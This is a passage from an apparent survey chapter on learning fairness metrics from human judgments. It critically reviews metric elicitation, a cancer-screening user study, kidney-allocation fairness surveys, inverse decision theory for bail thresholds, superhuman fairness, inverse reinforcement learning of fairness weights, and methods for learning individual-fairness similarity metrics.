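The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. The formula that Hiranandani and colleagues give for their simulations yields about 550 comparisons for two categories and two groups, and about 6,000 for three categories and three groups. These figures assume a very fine tolerance of 0.001 and four passes over every angle, although one pass is enough when there is only one angle to find. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a single pass, the simplest case would take about 80 comparisons. A patient expert could answer that many, but it is still four times as many questions as Srivastava asked.

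Noise limits how precise the result can be, but doesn't increase the number of questions. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person may answer wrongly when two classifiers differ in cost by less than some amount ε, and always answers correctly otherwise. Suppose the loan officer cannot detect differences below 0.01. Classifiers 1 and 2 differ by |0.25λ − 0.07|, so the officer's answer is unreliable if λ is between 0.24 and 0.32. More questions about equally similar pairs wouldn't help. In the general search, the error caused by noise shrinks only with the square root of ε, because costs are nearly flat around the best classifier. To halve that error, a person would have to detect differences a quarter as large. Mistakes in the error and gap weights also carry over into the estimate of λ.

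This model of human error is optimistic because it assumes people never answer easy questions carelessly, whereas Srivastava's response model assumed they often do. A single careless answer can make binary search fail. If the officer chose Classifier 1 by accident, the algorithm would discard every value above 0.28, including the true value of 0.4, and no later answer could bring it back.

### Costs that rise faster than the gap

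In the formula above, a gap of 20 points gets exactly twice the penalty of a gap of 10. But someone might overlook small gaps and object strongly to large ones. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses squared gaps, so doubling a gap quadruples its penalty. In its formula, the penalty for a gap in one error rate can also depend on the gap in another. The formula could even express demographic parity, provided the groups have the same share of qualified people.

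A smooth curve looks almost straight from close up, so the algorithm runs the linear search in several small regions and combines the slopes it finds to reconstruct the curve. Smaller regions make the straight-line approximation more accurate, but they also make the classifiers in each question more alike, and so harder to compare. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.01, the fair version needed an average of 332 comparisons for two categories and two groups, and about 19,000 for five categories and five groups. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for a quadratic cost function with no further restrictions. They suggest reducing the number of unknowns, for example by giving similar categories the same weights.

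The simulations show why the choice of weights matters. The researchers gave simulated people random quadratic cost functions and ranked a pool of classifiers trained on census income data. They compared each method's ranking with the simulated person's true ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The quadratic method scored 0.997, the earlier linear method scored 0.961, and a standard metric that weighted all errors and all gaps equally scored 0.376. Real people's weights may be closer to equal than the random ones used here, in which case the standard metric would do better.

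### Ten people and a cancer test

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tried the method on people, in what they describe as its first implementation. They recruited ten people aged 25 to 28, who all had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Half reported no knowledge of machine learning. Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), describes the same study in more detail and refers to fifteen subjects in one sentence. This seems to be a slip, since its tables list ten subjects and each person answered fifteen test questions.

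Participants saw two cancer-screening models side by side. A flow chart and a bar chart showed what each would do for 100 patients, and participants clicked on the one they preferred. The search continued until it had narrowed the weight on true negatives to a range of less than 0.05. The program then showed participants 15 random pairs, without announcing any change, so that the researchers could check whether the weights predicted their choices.

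| Weight on true negatives | Weight on true positives | Cost of a missed cancer, in false alarms | People | Agreement on the 15 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.969 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 0.859 | 6 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 0.672 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 0.641 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

Everyone put more weight on catching cancer, and six of the ten considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. The ratios are less exact than they look, especially at the top of the table. A search that ends at 0.031 narrows the weight only to between 0.016 and 0.047, so a missed cancer could be 20 to 63 times as bad as a false alarm.

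Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for their seemingly impressive agreement figures, but a rough one is easy to calculate. According to Hiranandani, the program drew the test pairs at random from a circle around the performance of a coin flip, so the differences between models pointed in every direction about equally often. Two sets of weights then disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. For someone with weights of 0.125 and 0.875, ordinary accuracy, which weights both equally, would predict about 80% of answers correctly, or 12 out of 15. Ignoring false alarms completely would predict about 95%.

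Scores of 13 out of 15 are therefore weak evidence that the search had found a person's own weights. The better scores don't show that people were weighing one error against the other, since someone who always chose the model with fewer missed cancers would have scored just as well. Still, nobody was answering at random. The search used some of the best achievable models while the test used poor ones, so the results are also a small sign that weights can carry over from good models to poor ones.

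The human study did not involve groups and elicited only the accuracy part of the cost function. Both 2020 papers tested the gap weights and λ only on simulated respondents. The human study included no questions like the loan officer's about a group in which everyone is refused.

### Can people answer the questions?

The interviews after the study give the best evidence for asking people to compare models. All ten participants knew that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two models was easier than naming a number. This counts against a method Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney proposed in 2020. According to Hiranandani and colleagues, that method finds the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by asking people for ratios.

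Other observations are less encouraging for fairness. Before the search began, participants were uncomfortable answering practice questions such as how likely a new patient with cancer was to be labeled low risk, possibly because the flow chart ran in the opposite direction, from the model's label to the patient's true condition. But the answer to that question was a false-negative rate, and a fairness question would contain at least four such rates for each pair of groups, two for each model, or eight rates if false positives also mattered.

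After a few rounds, participants also simplified the task by looking only at the flow charts, and some looked only at the missed cancers and false alarms. They took longer to compare models that were close together, which Hiranandani sees as support for the assumption that errors occur mainly on close pairs. Several wanted to know more about the consequences of each mistake, such as the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. One participant tried to minimize missed cancers, "but not when very large number of false positives were there". That could be a linear trade-off, but it could also be a rule with a cutoff, which no single pair of weights can represent.

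Hiranandani and colleagues have two main answers to the concern that people can't compare tables of rates. The first is to use better charts, such as the flow charts in the user study, which came from earlier research with non-experts. The second is to avoid tables through A/B testing, in which an internet company tries two classifiers on different groups of users and treats the one with more engagement as preferred. This could produce thousands of comparisons, but engagement measures what keeps people using a product, not what they consider fair. For example, a bank can't learn whether its refusals are fair by counting how many people come back. For fairness, charts seem more promising.

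### Is there a cost function to find?

A harder problem is that the search returns weights even if the person has none. It uses close to the minimum number of questions, so there are few extra answers that could contradict the others. When answers do conflict, it applies a default rule and continues. Someone who clicked at random would receive weights to three decimal places, just as the ten participants did. Only the test questions could reveal this, and only if they included difficult trade-offs, because almost any reasonable weights predict the easy choices.

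Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a particular formula can be restrictive, so they show how to extend the method from quadratic functions to polynomials of any degree. But each extension requires more questions, and the formulas still depend only on error rates. Tong's participants judged the same gap in accuracy differently depending on what they knew about its cause, which no function of error rates can reproduce. Kandul's students changed their choice of metric after thinking about who deserved help, so the weights may also depend on how people prepare for the questions, apart from any tendency to change their answers when asked again.

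The researchers argue that weights learned on one dataset can be used on another as long as the expert believes the context and trade-offs are the same. This condition is hard to meet if preferences depend on the reasons for a gap. A λ that a loan officer chose while thinking about past discrimination may be wrong for a gap caused by missing data, even if the error rates are identical.

They also leave open who should answer. In the cancer example, a doctor's experience is a good reason to use the doctor's weights. In lending, the officer who bears the cost of bad loans and the applicant who is harmed by a wrongful refusal could both answer consistently and end up with very different values of λ. Hiranandani and colleagues advise caution when eliciting fairness metrics, because a failure could make matters worse for the groups the metric is supposed to protect.

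## Fitting weights to ratings and past decisions

Metric elicitation is efficient because each question depends on the answers before it. Researchers often can't adapt their questions this way. They may have only a survey in which everyone answered the same questions, or a record of decisions that judges, doctors or loan officers made in their ordinary work. They then have to find the weights that best fit the data, which may not include the comparisons needed to determine those weights.

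### Rating a tool for kidney offers

A US transplant surgeon who is offered a donor kidney can accept it for a patient or wait for a better one. Since January 2023, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) has provided a tool to help with this choice. It predicts how long the patient will wait for the next offer of a high-quality kidney and how likely the patient is to die before then. Age is the only demographic characteristic the tool uses.

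Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, asked members of the public whether this tool is fair. They recruited 85 people online, of whom 83 passed the attention checks. Each participant saw ten donors, with ten possible recipients for each. A table listed every recipient's age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant, distance from the hospital and two predictions. It also showed the surgeon's decision. One or two of the ten recipients had received the kidney. For each donor, participants rated the tool's fairness between older and younger recipients, between women and men, and between Black recipients and everyone else, each on a scale from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair).

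In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) had earlier used almost the same survey for a different tool, which predicts whether a surgeon will accept a kidney. They concluded that participants considered it fair. Both papers describe 85 recruits from December 2023 with identical demographics, so they probably share participants.

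### Three criteria for numerical predictions

The UNOS tool predicts months and probabilities, so the researchers couldn't compare approval rates. They compared whole distributions instead, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx

The divergence is 0 if the distributions p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit. Let ŷ stand for the tool's two predictions, z for the surgeon's decision, and a and b for two groups. Each criterion requires a different divergence to be zero:

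- **Independence** compares P(ŷ | a) with P(ŷ | b). The groups should receive the same spread of predictions, which extends demographic parity to numbers.
- **Separation** compares P(ŷ | z, a) with P(ŷ | z, b). Predictions should have the same spread in both groups among recipients for whom surgeons made the same decision. This resembles equalized odds.
- **Sufficiency** compares P(z | ŷ, a) with P(z | ŷ, b). Recipients with the same predictions should have the same chance of getting the kidney, whatever their group. This resembles calibration.

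Equalized odds and calibration normally use the true outcome, but hospitals need two to five years to find out how a transplant turned out, so the surgeon's decision stands in for the outcome here. In their earlier paper, Telukunta and colleagues acknowledged that this substitution ignores the surgeons' own biases. If surgeons unfairly passed over older patients, a tool could satisfy both criteria by agreeing with them.

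### From divergences to ratings

The response model describes how a participant with certain weights would arrive at a rating:

1. For each donor, the participant works out the three divergences and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.
2. The participant takes a weighted average, ψ, which represents how unfair the tool seems. The three weights add up to 1.
3. The participant's impression varies randomly around ψ, following a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). The model divides this range into seven equal parts, from 7 for the fairest part to 1 for the least fair, and calculates the probability uᵢ that the impression falls in the part for rating i.
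4. The participant gives rating i with probability exp(λuᵢ) / Σ exp(λuⱼ), where λ sets how closely ratings follow these probabilities.

Telukunta and colleagues call this a mixed logit, a model that economists use for choices by people whose preferences differ. But their algorithm fits only one set of weights for the whole group. It starts with random weights and adjusts them 100 times. Each time, it predicts a rating for each donor, measures the average squared difference from the real ratings, and changes the weights to reduce that difference. If any of the new weights are negative or they don't add up to 1, it replaces them with the nearest set that meets both conditions.

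In simulations where everyone cared only about independence, the algorithm gave independence a weight of about 0.95. When a third of the simulated people held each criterion, the criterion with the largest weight changed from run to run. The algorithm can therefore find a consensus if people judge as the model assumes, but it still returns weights when there is no consensus.

### The fitted weights

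The researchers ran the fit separately for gender, race and age. The weights and divergences below are listed in the order independence, separation, sufficiency. The weighted total is the sum of the divergences, each multiplied by its weight.

| Comparison | Weights | Divergences | Weighted total | Rating from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29, 0.31, 0.40 | 0.09, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.12 | 7 |
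| Race | 0.14, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.13, 0.23, 0.02 | 0.13 | 7 |
| Age | 0.27, 0.39, 0.34 | 4.10, 3.66, 1.08 | 2.90 | 1 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that participants strongly preferred separation and sufficiency, the two criteria that involve the surgeon's decision. Together, these criteria received 71% of the weight for gender, 73% for age and 86% for race. Someone with no preference among the three criteria would give these two two-thirds of the weight, so only the weights for race suggest a clear preference. The researchers give no margins of error. Since the algorithm starts from random weights, it would also help to know how much the results vary between runs.

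They also take the low weight on independence for race as a sign that participants understood how surgeons use the tool. But the cases date from 2021 and 2022, when surgeons had the tool only in a 2022 pilot at 15 transplant programs, so most of these decisions can't have been responses to its predictions.

The weights make almost no difference to the totals. Equal weights would give 0.13 for gender, 0.13 for race and 2.95 for age. Any weights would put age far ahead, because its smallest divergence (1.08) is more than three times the largest one for gender or race (0.30). We therefore didn't need people's judgments to learn that the tool's predictions differ most by age.

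The weights are also hard to compare with each other because the divergences have different scales. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution and one group typically waits twice as long as another, the divergence is 0.19. If one group has a 10% chance of getting the kidney and the other has a 20% chance, the divergence is only 0.04, although the second rate is also double the first. Sufficiency compares yes-or-no decisions like these, so its divergences tend to be small. For gender, sufficiency has the largest weight but contributes only 3% of the total.

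The rescaling in the first step is supposed to deal with this, but it creates a worse problem. For each donor, it sets the largest and smallest of the three divergences to opposite ends of the scale. Divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 therefore rescale to the same values as divergences of 1, 2 and 3. The rescaled values no longer show whether a tool treats groups almost identically or very differently, so the large divergences for age can't directly explain age's rating of 1. The published formula also turns the largest divergence into 0, which is supposed to mean "fair". This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same mistake, the weights could point to the wrong criteria.

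### Can ten recipients reveal a distribution?

The model assumes that participants sense these divergences, which is hard to do from ten people. About a quarter of the recipients were Black, so a typical case had two or three, too few to show how predictions are spread within a group. Separation is even harder to judge, because if only one person received the kidney, there is nobody in the other group to compare with that person. Even across all ten donors, there were only 10 to 20 transplants, and perhaps three to five went to Black recipients if surgeons chose in proportion.

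Participants probably used something simpler. In the example Telukunta and colleagues print, the two recipients under 50 have a 1% or 2% risk of dying before the next good offer, while seven of the eight older ones have a risk of 16% to 35%. Someone could easily notice this difference and call the tool unfair to older people, even though older patients do face a higher risk of death. The table doesn't show who later died, so participants couldn't check the predictions. The researchers consider the difference medically justified, and advise UNOS to explain it to the public rather than remove it. So they treat the ratings as evidence about public trust, but don't accept them as correct.

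There may also be a problem with the displayed decisions. The examples in the two papers list the same ten recipients in a different order, but the kidney goes to a 43-year-old woman in one and a 72-year-old woman in the other. This could be just an error in an illustration, but if participants saw wrong decisions, we can't learn much about separation or sufficiency from their ratings.

### Opposite preferences among 837 people

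Fitting separate weights for each person would avoid forcing everyone into one compromise. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* attempted this with 837 Americans, who each made 20 choices between two models that predict which job applicants an employer will hire. Each question showed ten applicants with their race, expertise and actual result. The researchers fitted a logistic response model with seven weights to each person's choices, then clustered people with similar weights.

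Almost everyone fell into one of two clusters, with 377 and 368 people. The first valued specificity, the share of rejected applicants whom the model correctly predicted. It gave a negative weight to precision, the share of predicted hires who were hired. The second cluster had the opposite preferences. Neither seemed to care about the fairness metrics.

These camps are probably an artifact of the questions. The two models in a question were both right about eight applicants and differed on the other two, so either one model was perfect and the other made two mistakes, or each made one. Wrongly predicting a hire lowers both specificity and precision, while missing a hire normally lowers neither. A model therefore almost never did better than its rival on one of these metrics and worse on the other, so participants had practically no opportunity to choose between the two metrics.

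When two metrics move together like this, a large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other can nearly cancel out. Small chance variations in a person's answers then determine which metric gets the positive weight, especially with only 20 answers to fit seven weights. That would explain why the camps were almost equal in size and had nearly the same demographics.

The apparent indifference to fairness has a similar explanation. One fairness metric divided the rate at which a model predicted hires among Black applicants by the rate among white applicants. Someone who wants parity prefers a ratio of 1 to both 0.5 and 2. But the response model has a single weight for this ratio, so it can only represent people who always want it higher or always want it lower. A supporter of parity could get a weight near zero and look indifferent.

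The other 92 people formed three small clusters with stronger weights on fairness. The researchers link these clusters to characteristics such as programming experience, income and race, but the link between the smallest cluster and being non-white is based on four people. The sample is also unusual, since 94.8% of participants said they had developed a machine learning model. The experiment doesn't establish that people disagree about metrics in these ways, though they may well disagree.

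### Reading costs from a threshold

Past decisions have an advantage over ratings because they had real consequences, either for the decider or for someone else. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyze how to infer a person's priorities from such decisions. Their approach, inverse decision theory, works backward from the threshold a doctor uses for flagging patients to the weights that would make that threshold the best one.

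Suppose a judge must detain or release each defendant before trial. Let c be the cost of detaining someone who would not reoffend, and 1 − c the cost of releasing someone who would. As with the doctor, the costs determine the best threshold. Detention has the lower expected cost whenever the risk of reoffending is above c, so the judge's best threshold is c.

A judge who detains everyone with a risk above 30% therefore has a c of 0.3. The judge gives a wrongful detention a weight of 0.3 and a wrongful release a weight of 0.7, so a wrongful detention is 3/7 as bad. We can check this with ten defendants whose risk is exactly 30%. Detaining them all would wrong seven people, with a weight of 3 each, and releasing them all would be a mistake for three, with a weight of 7 each, so the total is 21 either way.

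Only uncertain cases reveal this threshold. Nearly every judge would release a defendant with a 1% risk and detain one with a 99% risk, whatever they think about the two mistakes. But if a judge releases someone with a 28% risk and detains someone with a 33% risk, c must lie between 0.28 and 0.33. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it is enough to observe

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Here p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If the right decision is always obvious, no number of decisions will identify c.

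This result assumes that the judge uses all the available information and always chooses the option with the lower expected loss, but real judges overlook things. Suppose two defendants have risks of 20% and 40%, but the judge ignores the information that separates them and considers both a 30% risk. A judge with a threshold of 25% will detain both, and a researcher who doesn't know what the judge ignored will conclude that the threshold is below 20%. Laidlaw and Russell show that researchers can still recover c with the same number of decisions if they know which information the judge ignored. If they don't know, they need further assumptions, and halving the error can take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

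The method can also test for unequal treatment by estimating a separate threshold for each group. If a judge detains Black defendants above a 25% risk and white defendants above 35%, the judge is treating a wrongful detention as 1/3 as bad as a wrongful release for Black defendants and 7/13 as bad for white defendants. Comparing the average reoffending rates of released defendants would be less reliable, because each group's average also depends on how many of its members are far below the threshold.

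For bail, the biggest practical difficulty is finding the true risks, which Laidlaw and Russell assume the researcher knows. We can't observe whether detained defendants would have reoffended if released. We can estimate their risk from similar defendants whom the judge released, but the judge may have released them for a good reason that isn't in the records.

### Beating human decisions on every measure

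If human decisions are full of mistakes, a developer may prefer to improve on them without working out the exact trade-off behind them. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) proposes training a model to do at least as well as human deciders on accuracy and several fairness metrics. If the model succeeds, its weighted score will be at least as good as the humans' for any non-negative weights on these measures, so nobody has to specify how much accuracy to give up for greater fairness.

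They call a model γ-superhuman if it matches or beats at least a share γ of the human sets of decisions on every measure. This share changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize directly, so they train the model to minimize a smoother penalty called subdominance:

Σ max(0, αₖ[fₖ(model) − fₖ(human)] + 1)

Here fₖ is the error rate or the size of a fairness gap, so lower is better. The penalty for a measure disappears only when the model beats the human by at least 1/αₖ. Suppose every αₖ is 20, so the required margin is 0.05. If the human has a 30% error rate and a fairness gap of 0.20, and the model has a 24% error rate and a gap of 0.18, the model's penalty is 0 for errors and 0.6 for the gap. Training will still push the model to reduce its gap, even though it already beats the human on both measures.

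When a model can't achieve every margin, it must again trade some measures off against others. A larger αₖ increases the penalty for each point by which the model falls short on that measure, so the αₖ values act as weights. The algorithm learns them during training. In one experiment, the learned weights were about 63 for errors, 36 for the demographic parity gap, 6 for the equalized odds gap and 5 for a gap in predictive accuracy. The two largest were for the measures on which the reference decisions were already good and therefore hard to beat. Although the developer doesn't have to choose these weights, they don't reflect anyone's considered view of fairness.

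Memarrast and colleagues generated the "human" decisions in their experiments by training existing fairness algorithms on census income data and on the COMPAS data. In some cases, they first changed 20% of the outcomes and group labels at random to imitate human error. The new model beat 96% to 100% of these sets of decisions on all four measures. One comparison method beat only 16% on the unaltered census data.

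On the clean COMPAS data, however, that comparison method also beat 100% of the reference decisions. It had a lower error rate than the new model (35% against 37%), a smaller demographic parity gap (0.01 against 0.04) and a smaller equalized odds gap (0.08 against 0.12), and was only slightly worse on the fourth measure. So a perfect superhuman score doesn't mean a model is the fairest available. If judges detain one group far more often than another for no good reason, a model can beat them by being a little less unfair. Memarrast and colleagues recognize this and say their method assumes well-intentioned decision-makers. They also expect it to do worse than a model trained on the right trade-off, if someone can specify or elicit that trade-off.

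### Learning an expert's weights

A superhuman model doesn't reveal what the deciders were trying to achieve, so a developer can't use it to apply the deciders' priorities elsewhere. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover those priorities. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward function that would make someone's observed behavior a good choice. Their reward function is a weighted sum of accuracy, fairness metrics and group rates, such as the share of each group that gets a favorable decision.

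Their algorithm, FairIRL, first calculates all these measures for the expert's decisions and for a random classifier. It finds the direction that best separates the expert's results from the classifier's and uses it as a first guess at the expert's weights. It then builds the best classifier for those weights and adds it to the comparison. The algorithm repeats these steps until it can barely separate the latest classifier's results from the expert's.

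A researcher using past decisions knows how each case turned out, but the expert didn't when making them. An algorithm with access to the outcomes could build a perfect classifier, which would make the expert's mistakes look deliberate. Blandin and Kash prevent this by requiring their classifiers to treat people with the same visible characteristics alike, regardless of the outcome.

The researchers tested the method on four experts, which were algorithms with known objectives. For the experts designed to achieve demographic parity and equal opportunity, the method gave a high weight to the matching criterion. For an expert that limited prediction errors in each group, the weights had no clear pattern. The researchers also learned weights from decisions about people in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. For the demographic parity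 and equal opportunity experts, these classifiers reproduced the fairness results better than models that copied the expert's decisions. Weights learned from income data also worked fairly well for predicting house prices in Boston.

This is good evidence that weights can carry over to new data when the expert has such weights. But different reward functions can explain the same decisions, as Blandin and Kash acknowledge. Suppose two groups have the same qualification rate, and an expert approves exactly the qualified people. The expert satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the developer can't tell from the decisions which one the expert cares about, if either. The difference would appear only when the model was used in a place where the groups' qualification rates differ, and by then the developer would already have chosen one criterion.

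### Do past decisions express what deciders think fair?

None of these three works tests this assumption on people. Laidlaw and Russell give mathematical proofs, and the other two use algorithms as deciders. An algorithm that optimizes demographic parity has a fairness criterion by design, but a surgeon or judge has many reasons for a decision besides fairness.

The kidney studies give examples of such reasons. The survey instructions explained that transplant centers accept or decline a kidney partly because of the time of day. Few people would call that a principle of fairness, but an algorithm that explains every decision with fairness weights would have to treat its effect as noise or attribute it to something else. New information can also change decisions. In the 2022 pilot of the UNOS tool, the acceptance rate for the offers concerned rose from 16.8% to 19.7%. If the tool caused this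 increase, surgeons with the same values made different decisions because they had new predictions. Weights fitted before and after the pilot could differ even if nobody's idea of fairness had changed.

Mistaken beliefs and unfair values can produce the same decisions. A judge who wants to apply the same 30% risk threshold to everyone, but overestimates every Black defendant's risk by ten percentage points, will detain Black defendants whose true risk is above 20%. A second judge might estimate every risk correctly and deliberately use a 20% threshold for Black defendants. Their decisions are identical, so no amount of decision data can distinguish the two judges. But the first judge would want a model to correct the disparity, while the second would want to keep it.

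Deciders also have their own interests. A judge may face public anger after releasing someone who commits a serious crime, but hear nothing about people jailed unnecessarily. A low threshold for detention could then reflect fear of criticism rather than a belief that wrongful detention is a minor harm. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, address a related problem with a Bayesian method for inferring how much agents value the welfare of others when the agents' own preferences are unknown. Learning about fairness from people who have something to gain requires separating their self-interest from their concern for others.

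Even a judge without such interests may, like some of Srivastava's participants, hold a procedural criterion that the researcher didn't include, such as applying one threshold to everyone. If the method measures only gaps in detention rates, the judge may appear to care little about fairness.

Laidlaw and Russell reasonably argue for using decisions anyway, because people may answer abstract questions about hypothetical models differently from how they act in real situations. That is a reason to use decisions alongside surveys, but not to treat every decision as an endorsement. Blandin and Kash suggest learning from a university admissions board known for its fairness, but someone must already have judged the board fair. A developer without such a board could at least show deciders what their record implies, for example that they treat a wrongful detention as 3/7 as bad as a wrongful release,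 and ask whether they agree. If they don't, the inferred weights describe a habit they would rather change.

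## Learning which people count as similar

Error rates and gaps describe how a model treats many people at once, whereas individual fairness compares people two at a time and needs a similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues left open where that metric should come from. Researchers who try to learn it from people's answers have to infer how far apart any two individuals are.

According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), quantifying how far apart two people are is difficult, if not impossible, even for experts. A loan officer, for example, has no practice in deciding whether two applicants differ by 0.3 or by 0.4. Researchers can instead ask easier questions, such as whether two people deserve the same treatment, or whether person i is more like person j or person k (a triplet query). They then need a method that turns the answers into a distance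 for every pair, including people whom no respondent has seen.

### Weights on features and how they combine

Most of these methods assume that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance. If x and y are lists of numbers that describe two people, the distance between them is

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)],

where K is a square matrix with one row and one column for each feature. K must be positive semi-definite, which means that the squared distance never comes out negative. If K has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, d is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

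Suppose we describe defendants by their number of prior convictions and their age in decades. If two defendants differ by c convictions and a decades, the squared distance is

d² = K₁₁c² + K₂₂a² + 2K₁₂ca.

The diagonal entries K₁₁ and K₂₂ set how much each feature matters, and the off-diagonal entry K₁₂ sets how differences in the two features combine. The last three columns of the table below give the squared distance between one defendant and another who has one more conviction, is 20 years older, or both.

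| What the matrix does | K₁₁ | K₂₂ | K₁₂ | One more conviction | 20 years older | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both features | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Ignores age | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compares convictions relative to age | 1 | 0.09 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The third matrix suits someone who thinks that older people have had more time to collect convictions, so that differences in age and convictions partly cancel out. It has rank 1 because it reduces each defendant to a single score, convictions minus 0.3 times age in decades, and measures how far apart the scores are. A matrix of rank r compares people on r such scores, so a lower rank leaves fewer numbers to learn. With 20 features, a full matrix has 210 numbers to learn, while a matrix of rank 3 has 57.

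A developer also needs a number L that converts the distance between two people into the largest allowed difference in their treatment. If L is 0.1, two defendants at a distance of 0.6 may differ by at most six percentage points in their chance of release.

The second matrix requires a model to treat people alike no matter how much they differ in age. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to make a metric ignore race or gender, even when many features are correlated with them. The paper's first method, FACE, starts from groups of examples that somebody considers comparable, such as the words "he" and "she". It finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most and gives them no weight, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the task.

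Their second method, EXPLORE, uses yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable. It models the probability of a "yes" as 2/(1 + exp(d²)), where d is the distance between the two people. This probability is 100% when d² is 0, 82% when d² is 0.36 and 54% when d² is 1. The algorithm looks for the matrix that makes the answers most probable.

FACE learns more from large groups, but only if their members differ mainly in irrelevant ways. If a panel grouped defendants of different races who also had very different records, FACE might reduce the weight on convictions. EXPLORE works better on such mixed data. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people generally agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so neither method learns several competing metrics.

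### Measuring distances from representatives

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) assumes no formula for the distance but assumes a great deal about the "human fairness arbiter" who answers the queries. Ilvento assumes that the arbiter is fair-minded, has no explicit biases, knows the field, answers honestly and consistently, and never changes opinion, and that if there are several arbiters, they all agree. Arbiters answer triplet queries, which Ilvento expects to be fairly easy, and a few numerical queries that ask for a distance between 0 and 1.

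The method works as follows:

1. Choose one person, r, as a representative.
2. Sort everyone else by their distance from r. Each comparison in the sort is a triplet query that asks whether r is more like x or y.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat this step for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch of the list the smaller number.
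4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

Sorting 1,000 people takes about 9,000 triplet queries. If their distances from r are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the third step takes 32 numerical answers. Asking for the distance between every pair would take almost 500,000 numerical answers.

Apart from the rounding in step 3, the estimate can't exceed the true distance, because of the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). If x is 0.7 from r and y is 0.4 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart. But the estimate can be much too low. Two people who are both 0.4 from r get an estimate of 0, although they could be 0.8 apart. Adding representatives helps because the algorithm can use the largest estimate for each pair without overstating the distance.

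Ilvento accepts low estimates because individual fairness only sets upper limits on differences in treatment. If the arbiter puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart, a model that uses an estimate of 0.05 will keep their chances of approval within five percentage points instead of ten, which is stricter than necessary. An estimate of 0.3 would allow a gap of thirty points between people whom the arbiter considers nearly alike. If a metric never overstates distances, it protects every pair from unequal treatment at least as much as the arbiter's own metric would.

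It doesn't protect people who ought to be treated differently. A metric that puts everyone at distance 0 never overstates a distance, but under it a model must give everyone the same chance. Ilvento gives the example of a hypothetical tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently. A learned metric may even reverse some of the arbiter's comparisons, placing a closer to c than to b when the arbiter thought a was more like b.

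The method therefore needs enough representatives to keep most distances from shrinking to almost nothing. Ilvento chooses them at random and calculates how many are enough. In one example, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. Ilvento's formula requires about 155 representatives to cover that 31% with 95% probability. Even then, the guarantee allows the method to understate their distances by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sorting 1,000 people for each of the 155 representatives would take about 1.4 million triplet queries in total.

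Ilvento describes these guarantees as conservative and aims only to show that the approach is possible. Knowing the form of the metric would help a great deal. For example, if it were straight-line distance in two dimensions, three well-placed representatives would be enough to locate everyone, much as a GPS receiver finds its position.

A bank also needs distances for people who apply next year. For each representative, the algorithm trains several classifiers to predict whether a person is within a set distance of that representative, such as 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. A vote among the classifiers then rounds the person's distance down to one of these thresholds. If such classifiers can learn from the available data, then with high probability the combined metric will overstate distances by more than the gap between thresholds for only a small share of pairs. That share could still include most pairs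 that involve members of a small minority, who would then lose the protection the metric is supposed to provide.

The classifiers may also lack information that the arbiter would use. Ilvento mentions a college applicant who spent a year away from school. An arbiter would want to know whether the applicant was ill or suspended, and if the data don't include the reason, no classifier can reproduce the arbiter's judgment. Ilvento thinks a failure to generalize could be useful, since it may show that people should keep overseeing these decisions.

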